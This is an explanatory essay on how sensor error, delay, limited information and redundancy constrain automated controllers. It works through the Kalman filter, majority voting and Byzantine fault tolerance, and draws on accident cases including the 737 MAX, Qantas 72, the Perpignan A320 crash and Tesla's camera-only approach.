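Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, found that earlier methods overestimated how much information sensors provide, because they assumed an uncontrolled system. If a car's sideways position and its sensor's random error are normally distributed with spreads *s* and *σ*, a reading supplies ½ log₂(1 + *s*²/*σ*²) bits. With a sensor error of 10 centimetres, that is 4.3 bits for a car wandering with a spread of 2 metres, but only 1.2 bits for one that a good controller keeps to a spread of 20 centimetres.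 Allowing for this gives a tighter lower limit on cost, a penalty for error and effort. In a simple test problem with a known answer, the limit was over 80 per cent of the true minimum cost at moderate sensor noise. They add that engineers still have few general tools for calculating such limits.

### Combining two sensors

When two sensors measure the same distance, a program can do better than either alone by giving more weight to the more precise one. The usual method is inverse-variance weighting. If sensor A has standard deviation *σ*_A (the typical size of its random error) and sensor B has *σ*_B, then

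weight of A = (1/*σ*_A²) / (1/*σ*_A² + 1/*σ*_B²)

standard deviation of the result = 1/√(1/*σ*_A² + 1/*σ*_B²)

With standard deviations of 1 metre for A and 2 metres for B, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined value has a standard deviation of 0.89 metres. Adding the poorer sensor therefore makes the estimate more accurate than A's reading alone, provided that the two sensors' errors are independent and each averages zero.

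If B has an undetected bias of 10 metres and the obstacle is 20 metres away, A still reads about 20, B reads about 30, and the combined value is about 22. That is 2 metres too far, but the program still reports a standard deviation of 0.89 metres. A 2-metre error was enough to cause a collision in the earlier example of a car approaching an obstacle at 17 mph.

Taking more readings widens the gap between the actual error and the reported uncertainty. Averaging 100 readings from each sensor reduces the random error to 0.09 metres, because random errors partly cancel, but leaves the bias unchanged. The result is still 2 metres wrong, which is 22 times its reported standard deviation.

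Adding B therefore reduces the typical error by 0.11 metres when B is sound, but makes the combined value worse than A alone once B's bias exceeds about 2.2 metres. The weighting formula does not use the 10-metre gap between the readings. A separate test could use that gap to detect the bias, and with more sensors, a majority of sound readings might allow the system to reject B's.

### Predicting and correcting

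A controller that tracks a moving object can use its own prediction as another source. The Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, does this by repeating two steps:

1. Predict. The filter calculates where the object should be now from its last estimate and speed. Its uncertainty grows, because the motion is never perfectly predictable.
2. Correct. It takes a new reading and moves the estimate part of the way towards it.

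The correction is

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction)

*K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction and *R* that of the reading. Suppose the filter predicts a distance of 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a sensor with a standard deviation of 2 metres reads 22. *K* is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the new estimate is 20.4 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.89. This is inverse-variance weighting again, with the prediction in place of sensor A.

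The filter handles missing data well. If a reading fails to arrive, it skips the correction and continues from its prediction. Suppose each prediction adds 0.2 square metres of variance, which keeps *K* at 0.2 while readings arrive normally. After five missing readings, the reported standard deviation rises from 0.89 to 1.34 metres. The controller can allow for the poorer estimate by slowing down.

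A wrong reading is harder to handle. The table compares a single reading that is 10 metres too long with a sensor whose readings are all 10 metres too long. Both cases use the same filter, on the assumption that it gets the object's speed from another source. The table shows only the error that the fault causes.

| Readings since the fault began | One bad reading, then good ones | Every reading 10 m too long |
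|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 5 | 0.8 m | 6.7 m |
| 10 | 0.3 m | 8.9 m |
| 20 | 0.03 m | 9.9 m |

A single bad reading distorts the filter's estimate only briefly, but a lasting bias eventually shifts the estimate by almost the full amount of the bias. In both cases the filter's calculated standard deviation stays at 0.89 metres, however wrong the readings are, because a standard filter derives its uncertainty from the noise levels its designers assumed, not from the readings.

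Past readings help only if the program keeps using them, which Uber's software at Tempe failed to do whenever its classification changed.

### A helicopter with the wrong time

On 22 May 2021 a fault of this kind affected Ingenuity, NASA's small helicopter on Mars. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, describes what happened.

Ingenuity estimated its motion from sensors that measured acceleration and rotation, and its controller adjusted the flight 500 times a second. Small errors in those measurements add up, so a camera also photographed the ground 30 times a second. The software used each picture's timestamp to predict where rocks and ripples in the sand should appear, then used any difference from the actual picture to correct the motion estimate.

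About 54 seconds into the flight, the system lost one picture, and every later picture arrived with the wrong time attached. The lost picture alone would have mattered little, but the wrong times made the software keep correcting errors that did not exist. The helicopter rocked back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees. NASA does not give the size of the timing error. If it was one frame, a thirtieth of a second, the helicopter would have moved about 13 centimetres in that time at its planned speed of 4 metres per second.

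Ingenuity still landed safely, within about 5 metres of its target. Its designers had given the controller a wide stability margin, so it could tolerate large errors, including timing errors, without losing control. They had also programmed it to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent, to keep the motion estimate smooth, and the rocking ended once it did so.

A radio signal takes minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so nobody could have intervened, and the software did not repair the timestamps. The helicopter survived because the margin was larger than the fault. One successful landing does not guarantee that the margin will be larger than the next fault.

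### What delay costs

At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a car travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. If its software treats position data that old as current, it places the car 3 metres behind its true position.

A controller that knows the age of its data can correct for most of this error by prediction. If it assumes a constant speed when the car has been braking at 8 metres per second squared, the error remaining after a tenth of a second is ½ × 8 × 0.1², or 4 centimetres. A known delay therefore causes little error when motion is smooth, but a wrong timestamp can leave the full 3 metres uncorrected. Prediction cannot account for a child who has not yet appeared in the data, so in that case every tenth of a second of delay shortens the distance left for braking.

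Delay does more harm in an unstable system, where a small error grows by itself. A stick balanced upright on a hand, for example, falls faster the further it leans. If the error grows exponentially at rate *p*, it increases by a factor of *e*^(*pτ*) during a delay of *τ* seconds, before any response can take effect.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove a related limit for a simplified model of the stick. Any controller must amplify sensor noise at some frequency by a factor of at least *e*^(*pτ*). For a light stick, *p* is about √(*g*/*l*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *l* is two-thirds of the stick's length. For the delay *τ*, the table uses their typical human value of 0.3 seconds and an assumed machine value of 0.05 seconds.

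| Stick | Growth rate *p* | Minimum amplification, 0.3 s delay | Minimum amplification, 0.05 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m long | 3.1 per second | 2.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.3 m long | 7.0 per second | 8.2 times | 1.4 times |

The short stick is harder to balance because it falls faster, just as a ruler is harder to balance than a broom handle. The machine's advantage is also greater with the short stick, which supports the argument from speed for unstable systems in particular.

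The limit also depends on what the sensor measures. The figures above assume the person watches a point at least two-thirds of the way up the stick. Watching a point one-third of the way up the longer stick raises the minimum from 2.6 times to about 15 times, even if the eye is just as accurate. That point can appear nearly still while the stick swings.

*How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) applies such limits to learned controllers and notes that a basic version holds for linear systems with one input, one output and a linear controller. In a linear system, doubling a disturbance doubles its effect. Real vehicles are approximately linear only near a steady condition such as level flight, so the exact figures do not apply to a car skidding on ice.

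### How much information stability requires

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum flow of information that a controller needs to keep an unstable linear system under control. An eigenvalue, *λ*, is the factor by which the system multiplies an error of a particular kind at each time step. A magnitude above 1 means that the error grows. To stabilise the system, the controller must receive more than

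Σ log₂|*λ*ᵢ| bits per step

where the sum covers all the eigenvalues with magnitudes above 1. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, extended this result to systems with random disturbances. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter among those who proved more general versions.

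If an error doubles at each step, the requirement is log₂ 2, or one bit. Suppose the controller can only place the error within a range 8 metres wide. After one step that range is 16 metres wide, and an unpredictable disturbance, such as a gust, adds another metre. A one-bit message can identify which half of the range contains the error, and a two-bit message which quarter.

| Information per step | Width after 1 step | After 4 steps | After 10 steps |
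|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 m | 143 m | 9,215 m |
| 1 bit | 8.5 m | 9 + 1 = 10 m | 13 m |
| 2 bits | 4.25 m | 0.97 m | 0.51 m |

One bit halves the range, which cancels the doubling, but each step adds half a metre of new uncertainty, so the range grows without limit. With two bits, the range shrinks towards half a metre. Commands cannot change these widths, because a command moves the whole range without narrowing it.

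*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of possible messages a controller needs when that number is the same at every step. If each step multiplies the error by *a*, the controller needs ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 possible messages, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down to a whole number. Exact doubling therefore requires three possible messages, while any factor from 1 up to but not including 2 requires only two, such as "too far left" and "too far right".

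A stable system can still be inaccurate. If disturbances never exceed *B* per step, the best guarantee with two messages is an error of at most *B*/(1 − *a*/2). For disturbances of up to 10 centimetres, that is 40 centimetres when *a* is 1.5 and 2 metres when *a* is 1.9. Both systems are stable, but an error of 2 metres is enough to take a car out of its lane.

The theorem also relies on conditions that a vehicle may not meet:

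- The system is linear, and the controller knows how it behaves. For nonlinear systems, holding a state near one point and recovering from anywhere are different problems, with no single formula for both.
- Messages arrive without errors. With a noisy link, the average rate is not enough, because the controller must become steadily more certain of old messages as time passes. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* uses a stricter measure of the link for this reason.
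- The actuators are strong enough to make any correction that the controller commands.
- The method of encoding can adapt. Nair and Evans showed that if disturbances have no upper limit, a fixed measuring scale eventually fails at any data rate, because some disturbance will push the system far off the scale. Kostina and colleagues avoid this by checking regularly whether the error has escaped the expected range and widening the search if it has.

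The minimum is tiny compared with what sensors produce. By the same formula, the 30-centimetre stick requires about 10 bits per second, while a video camera can deliver millions. A shortage of bits therefore seldom endangers a car or an aircraft. A camera covered in mud can still send millions of bits a second, but almost none of them carry information about the road.

### Two premises of the argument from bad input

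A controller's output depends on its input, as the argument from bad input claims, but the strength of that dependence varies. A 10-metre error in one sensor moved the estimate by 2 metres when another sensor also supplied corrections, and by almost 10 metres when the faulty sensor was the only source of them. The dependence does no harm if the right action is the same across the whole range of the error.

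The third premise is that the controller cannot notice or repair the fault in the time left. This is provably true when two situations produce the same inputs, including all sensor data, past readings and stored knowledge, because no controller can then tell them apart. Suppose a car relies only on radar and receives identical echoes from stopped lorries and bridges, with one echo in 1,000 coming from a lorry. A controller that always brakes makes 999 false stops for each lorry, and one that never brakes hits every lorry. Braking at random only mixes the two errors. The remedy has to come from outside the program, through another sensor or a lower speed.

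This limit applies equally to people. Low sun degrades what a driver sees as well as what a camera records, and Leong and Doyle apply their limit to the human brain as well as to machines. Bad input is therefore a reason to prefer a person to a machine only where the person has better information or makes better use of the same information.

Where the inputs do differ, mathematics alone can't settle the third premise. We can prove that the necessary information exists, but not that a given program will find it within half a second. That is an empirical question, and the answer varies among the accidents already described. The readings were sufficient at Tempe but perhaps not at LaGuardia. Ingenuity landed even though it neither noticed nor repaired its fault, so even where the third premise is true, the conclusion also requires a fault too large for the controller's margin.

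## Redundant sensors and voting

A second sensor gives a controller a chance to notice that a reading is wrong, which no calculation on a single reading can provide. But if two sensors of the same kind disagree, with one reporting 5 degrees and the other 26, the controller cannot tell which is at fault. It can only stop relying on both, which is acceptable when it can do without the function that needs them. With three sensors, it can discard the odd one out and continue. Voting means choosing among redundant readings by majority, median or agreement.

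Dissimilar sensors, such as a camera and a radar, observe the same thing by different physical means. A single cause is less likely to disable both, but their readings are harder to compare because a radar measures distance directly, while a camera's software has to work it out from an image.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose each of three sensors has a probability *p* of being wrong when the controller needs it, and the vote fails if at least two are wrong. There are three ways for exactly two to be wrong, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and one way for all three to be wrong, with probability *p*³. If the failures are independent, then

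chance that the vote fails = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* = 0.001, the vote fails about 3 times in a million, compared with 1,000 times for a single sensor. A pair of sensors disagrees about 2,000 times in a million, because either one can fail. The pair therefore loses its function twice as often as a single sensor, but it rarely acts on a false value.

The formula slightly overstates the risk from independent faults, because the median is still the good reading if one sensor reads too high and another too low. But assuming that faults are independent understates the risk, and this error matters far more.

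A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several supposedly independent components together. Let *β* be the share of each sensor's failures that hit all the sensors at once. The chance that the vote fails is then approximately

*βp* + 3((1 − *β*)*p*)² − 2((1 − *β*)*p*)³

The table uses *p* = 0.001 again and adds a system with five sensors, three of which must be right. The values of *β* are illustrative.

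| Share of failures that hit all sensors | Three sensors: failed votes per million | Five sensors: failed votes per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 13 | 10 |
| 5% | 53 | 50 |
| 10% | 102 | 100 |

At 5 per cent, the common cause accounts for 50 of the 53 failures, so adding two sensors removes only the other three. Making each sensor ten times more reliable cuts the total about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if there were no common cause. Designers therefore gain more from reducing shared causes of failure than from adding identical sensors.

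### Boeing 737 MAX: a second sensor that the system ignored

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX measures this angle with a vane on each side of the nose. An automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down when the angle was high, but it used only one of the two vanes on any given flight.

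MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface at the tail, for up to about nine seconds at a time. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found in its final report that the left sensor, which mechanics had installed the day before, read 21 degrees too high because it had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees, while the right never read above 15.3.

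Investigators disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* describes the French bureau's conclusion that something struck the vane, most likely a bird. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault. The other sensor was working on either account.

The spare sensor did not prevent these crashes because MCAS never compared the two readings. Subtracting one from the other would have exposed the fault on both flights. Boeing had relied on the crew to recognise and counter a false activation. According to FlightGlobal, the BEA criticised the Ethiopian crew for carrying out only one of the immediate actions that a stall warning requires. It also believed that this warning, a violent shaking of the control column, put them under rapidly growing stress before MCAS activated. The same faulty sensor set off both the warning and MCAS, so it distracted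 the pilots who were meant to counter the false activation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares the readings from both vanes and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once for each real rise in the angle, and the pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the column. The comparison would have caught both faults, but it would miss two vanes stuck at the same wrong angle.

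### XL Airways Germany 888T: a wrong majority

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 leased by XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan for checks before its return to Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011), both BEA investigators, report that later tests showed a high-pressure jet could force a little water into a sensor's casing, enough to block the sensor once the water froze.

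BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* records that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet and did not move again. Albright (2016), in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, gives their positions as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Once the aircraft's angle changed, the readings were false but still agreed with each other.

About an hour into the flight, the crew decided to check the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling. They had planned to do this at a much higher altitude, but air traffic control had refused some of the manoeuvres, and they improvised the check at about 4,000 feet during the approach. They reduced thrust, let the speed fall and waited for the protection to act, but the two frozen sensors had disabled it and made the cockpit display show the wrong minimum speeds.

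The third sensor still worked, and the stall warning, which could use its reading, sounded close to the correct angle. The captain increased thrust and lowered the nose. The flight controls soon switched to a simpler mode without automatic trim, and the stabiliser stayed fully nose-up. The nose rose past 50 degrees, the captain lost control and the aircraft fell into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

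Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019) presents the accident as an example of the flaw in majority voting, because two failed sensors outvoted the good one. Two simultaneous failures look extremely rare if the calculation assumes that sensors fail independently, but here one careless rinse affected both sensors, and the same cold air then froze them. The accident counts against the assumption that readings which agree are probably right.

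Besides the bad sensors, the BEA's final report, as summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation, lists the crew's lack of training and experience in such checks as a cause. If the crew had tested the protection at a safer height, they would have had more room to recover when it failed.

In a later incident, the vote itself went wrong. In 2014, two sensors on an Airbus A321 froze as it climbed near Pamplona, Spain. This time the protection activated when there was no danger of a stall, and pushed the nose down. According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, after about a minute of descent a flight computer rejected the third sensor's data because they differed from the frozen sensors' data. The crew could then hold the aircraft level, but only by keeping the sidestick two-thirds of the way back.

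The fault also misled technicians on the ground, who suggested switching off the data unit connected to the good sensor if necessary. The crew did so, saw no change and switched it on again. About a quarter of an hour later, the technicians suggested that the other two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off the data unit connected to one of them, which left the protection without enough data to operate, and the nose-down command stopped.

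Two frozen sensors caused a missed activation at Perpignan and later a false one near Pamplona. EASA's *AD 2015-0135R3* cites such a double blockage as the reason for replacing sensors across the A320 family. A rule published by the US Department of Transportation required airlines to replace the elevator aileron computers with versions better able to detect several blocked sensors at once. The same type of computer was later suspected in the JetBlue A320 upset. After the Perpignan crash, the BEA also made recommendations on check flights, equipment testing, changes of control mode and recovery from an approaching stall.

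### Qantas 72: one bad unit against two good ones

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), traces the cause to one of the three units that processed air and motion data, while the other two worked normally throughout.

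The faulty unit sent brief false values, or spikes, among correct ones. It often attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, the kind of mislabelling described earlier. The unit did not flag the false angle-of-attack data as invalid.

A median would have rejected the spikes, because two sensors still gave the right angle. But Airbus had a sensible reason for not relying on one. Sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage, so if the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same direction and outvote the sensor on the left. The flight control computers instead averaged sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and used the median only as a check.

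If either reading differed too much from the median, the computers ignored both current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the average of the current readings without comparing them with the median, so a second short spike at that moment could enter the average. Airbus's simulation of the first pitch-down used the following values.

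| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike begins | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| First spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds after the first spike began, with a second spike present | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |

At 26 degrees, the computers calculated that the aircraft was close to stalling. One protective function commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and another added 6. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but his input had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft descended 690 feet before returning to its original height.

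Redundant computers did not prevent a second pitch-down. Each of the three primary computers had a command channel and a monitoring channel. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels, but from the same specification. The channels sampled the data at slightly different times, so they disagreed after the spike, and the first computer handed control of the elevators to another. That computer used the same rule for angle of attack, and it commanded a weaker pitch-down 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first. The shared specification was a common cause of both pitch-downs, so switching between the primary computers could not remove it.

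Qantas 72 showed that two good sensors are not always enough to overrule a bad one. Taking the median of the three readings would have excluded the bad data, but Airbus used a method it had built to solve a different problem, and that method let the bad data through. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and it judged that this rate fell within the certification limit for a failure of that severity.

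While developing the A330 and A340, Airbus had also considered whether two sensors could fail together in the same way and outvote the correct one. It judged this "extremely improbable" on those aircraft. The Perpignan crash, which involved a different Airbus type, happened seven weeks after the Qantas accident.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for shutting down a faulty unit, then redesigned the algorithm. The unit's manufacturer improved the built-in tests at Airbus's request. The ATSB could not establish why the unit had started mislabelling data. It considered a high-energy particle a possible cause but lacked the evidence to decide.

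### When computers receive different values

A two-out-of-three vote assumes that the computer counting the votes receives all three readings intact. When several computers count separately, they may not receive the same readings. For example, a worn transmitter can send a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, which one computer reads as 0 and another as 1. This is an inconsistent fault, in which different recipients get different information from the same component.

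Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease worked on the problem at SRI, a Californian research institute that was designing a fault-tolerant aircraft control computer called SIFT for NASA. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), they compared the computers to generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. They proved that if messages are unsigned, agreement despite *m* such faults requires at least

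3*m* + 1 participants

A computer can alter an unsigned message when passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. Tolerating one fault therefore requires four participants, and tolerating two requires seven.

To see why three computers are too few, suppose computer A sends a command to B and C, which then send each other the command they received. All non-faulty computers must follow the same command, and if A is not faulty, that must be the command A sent.

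1. B receives "up" from A, while C reports having received "down". If C is the faulty one, B must follow "up".
2. C receives "down" from A, while B reports having received "up". If B is the faulty one, C must follow "down".
3. Now suppose A is faulty and sends "up" to B and "down" to C. B has exactly the same information as in step 1, so it follows "up". C has the same information as in step 2, so it follows "down". Two sound computers now disagree.

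A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D exchange what they received from A, and each takes the majority of the three values. If A is faulty, the other three hold the same set of values and reach the same answer. If C is faulty, B and D each hold A's true command twice, so C cannot change the result. If every message carried a signature that no other computer could forge, recipients could detect an altered message, and the minimum of 3*m* + 1 would no longer apply.

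The Qantas aircraft had a similar but milder fault. Its command and monitoring channels sampled the same data source at different moments, so one faulty unit gave them different values for the same angle.

### The corrupted-sensor limit

A vehicle's sensors usually measure several related quantities, such as position, speed and acceleration, rather than one quantity three times. A controller can use the laws of motion to check these measurements against each other. A system is observable if its full state can be worked out from its sensor readings over time.

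Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014), in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*, found how many false sensors such checks can overcome. They considered a noiseless linear system in which an attacker can make any *q* sensors report anything, and the controller does not know which ones. The controller can recover the true state only if the system remains observable after any 2*q* sensors are removed.

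The factor of two comes from the same kind of argument as the limit on identical inputs. Suppose two states would produce the same readings on all but 2*q* sensors, and split those sensors into two groups of *q*. In one case, the vehicle is in the first state and the attacker makes the first group give the readings for the second state. In the other, the vehicle is in the second state and the attacker makes the second group give the readings for the first state. Both cases produce the same readings, so no program can distinguish them.

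For example, a car moving along a lane might have two position sensors and a speedometer. Removing both position sensors leaves only the speedometer, which cannot show where the car started, so the car cannot tolerate even one false sensor. If one position sensor always reads 10 metres too far ahead, the changes in both position readings still match the speedometer, and the controller cannot tell which position is right. A third position sensor would allow it to identify the false one. In practice, many faults are easier to detect than this worst case. If the false position drifted by a metre every second, comparing it with the speedometer would reveal the fault.

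Shoukry and Tabuada (2016), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, developed practical estimators based on this condition. Having enough sensors does not guarantee that the controller can identify the false ones in time. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, proved that the general task is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The number of possible sets of false sensors rises from three when one of three sensors is false to 15,504 when five of 20 are.

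By this limit, outvoting the two frozen sensors at Perpignan would have required five angle-of-attack sensors, and water might have frozen in the additional ones too. Checking the sensors against other instruments works better. In still air, the angle of attack is roughly the aircraft's pitch angle minus its flight path angle, and motion sensors can help measure both without a vane. After the 737 MAX crashes, the European regulator asked Boeing to develop a third angle-of-attack value calculated this way from other instruments.

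### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Companies disagree about whether a self-driving car needs more than one type of sensor. Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar.

Supporters of cameras point out that people drive mainly by sight, and that traffic lights, road signs and hand signals are all visual. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to millions of cars, which can then record rare situations for training. In August 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that radar and lidar make a car less safe because its software has to choose which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict.

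Musk's objection is partly right, because two sensors alone cannot reveal which is wrong, and in the earlier example of weighted fusion, a biased second sensor made the estimate worse. But his argument applies to how a particular program uses the readings, not to having the extra sensor. A program can ignore a reading, so an additional sensor cannot lower the best possible performance. Removing the radar eliminates the disagreement but leaves the camera's error. MCAS likewise had no disagreement to resolve, because it used only one vane.

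A stronger argument for Tesla's approach is that the sensors are often not the weak point. At Tempe, and in the emergency-braking tests by Theodoridis and colleagues, the hazard was detectable but the software responded badly, so better software might have helped more than another sensor.

The best argument for Waymo's approach is that it reduces the risk of common-cause failure. Low sun, fog or darkness can impair several cameras at once, so eight cameras are not eight independent votes. Radar works in the dark and copes well with fog, while lidar supplies its own light. Bad weather can still affect both, for example when heavy rain and spray interfere with lidar, but the three kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together.

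Evidence from the road does not settle the dispute. Musk claimed that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because their sensors conflicted, but Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025 with all three kinds of sensor. That disproves his example, though not his general claim. Waymo's low crash rates show that a car can combine different kinds of sensor successfully, but not how much the sensors contribute, and Tesla publishes no driverless mileage for comparison. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's system performs in poor visibility, but crashes in those conditions would still have to be compared with those of similar cars that have radar or lidar.

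The case for using different types of sensor is stronger for a car that must drive itself in glare, fog and darkness, because adding cameras does little when the same conditions impair them all. A camera-only car could reduce the risk by slowing down whenever its view deteriorates, but it would have to detect the deterioration from the same impaired images.

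## Detecting bad input and falling back

A car that slows down when its view deteriorates must first detect the deterioration. Engineers call this fault detection. Any controller that might receive bad input needs both fault detection and a fallback, and either can fail while the other works. The fallback is what the system does once it classifies its input or function as unreliable.

### Checks on a reading

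The simplest check is a range check, which rejects a value that cannot be right, such as a negative distance. A rate check rejects a change too fast to be real. The program can also compare a sensor's reading with a predicted value or with another sensor's reading. The accidents already described show what each check can catch or miss.

| Check | A fault it could catch | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
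| Range | The 50.6° spikes on Qantas 72, far beyond the angle at which an airliner stalls | The frozen sensors at Perpignan, which read about 4° |
| Rate of change | The Ethiopian Airlines sensor, which jumped to 74.5° in about a second | The Lion Air sensor, which read 21° too high throughout the flight |
| Comparison with a prediction | The Perpignan sensors, which stayed still as the aircraft slowed and its nose rose | A bias that grows so slowly that the prediction follows it |
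| Comparison with another sensor | The faulty vane on either 737 MAX flight | Two sensors frozen at similar angles |

A false reading can pass every check. Rejecting a true reading is a harder problem in split-second control, because a real emergency can look like a fault. When another car cuts in, the measured gap may drop from 40 metres to 10 between two readings. A rate check that rejects the second reading will delay emergency braking.

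### Choosing the threshold

Every check needs a threshold, and random noise will sometimes cross it when nothing is wrong. Suppose a system runs 10 checks a second. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the system raises one about every 28 hours. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it raises one about every 17 minutes.

Requiring three flags in a row would remove most of these alarms, but the third flag comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time. The wait would lengthen the 0.35-second delay assumed for the car in Santa Monica by more than half.

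A strict threshold also lets more real faults through. In the earlier Kalman filter example, the prediction had a standard deviation of 1 metre and the sensor 2 metres. With no fault, the gap between reading and prediction has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 metres. The table assumes normally distributed noise.

| False-alarm chance per check | Gap that triggers an alarm | Chance of flagging a 10 m error on the first reading | Chance of flagging a 2 m error on the first reading |
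|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7 m | 72% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.9 m | 34% | 0.003% |

Neither threshold is much use against the 2-metre error, which was enough to cause a collision at 17 mph. The check also gets weaker as the fault continues, because each false reading pulls the prediction towards it. A lasting 10-metre error produces an average gap of 10 metres on the first reading, 8 on the second and 6.4 on the third. Even at the looser threshold, the chance that all three are flagged is only about 4 per cent. Designers can avoid this by making the filter ignore a flagged reading until later readings confirm or contradict it. Qantas 72 showed the danger of accepting the next reading without checking it.

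The right alarm threshold depends on what the fallback does. Passengers may tolerate several alarms an hour if each one only makes the car slow slightly, but even one every 28 hours is far too many if it triggers an emergency stop on a motorway.

### Scenes unlike the training data

A photograph of an overturned lorry can pass all of these checks because the camera is working properly. The system also needs to detect when a scene differs from those it was trained on, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The simplest method flags an image if the model gives a low score to every type of object it was trained to recognise. Other methods measure how far the model's internal description of an image is from its descriptions of the training images.

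*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared dozens of such detectors. Each detector's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On a large collection of photographs, the better methods scored above 90 per cent when the unfamiliar images looked very different from the training images. When the two looked similar, the simplest method scored about 76 per cent and most of the others did little better. Scores fell sharply when the detectors also had to accept familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as a blurred picture, as a car's detector must whenever the weather changes.

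Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem lies in the approach. A model may assign low confidence to an ordinary but ambiguous image, and high confidence to a kind of object that was not in its training data, so its uncertainty is a poor measure of unfamiliarity. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that under some conditions no learning method can guarantee good detection, though they also found conditions under which one can.

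*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tests how well models mark unusual objects, such as animals, in real photographs of road scenes. Newer methods do much better on it than early ones, but one of its two main test sets has only 100 images, far too few to measure a false-alarm rate of one in a million. A detector that wrongly flagged one image in 100 would look good on such a test, but in a car that checked 10 images a second, it would raise a false alarm every 10 seconds on average.

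### Tesla's cameras in glare, dust and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras could not see well enough and to warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating this software in October 2024 and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

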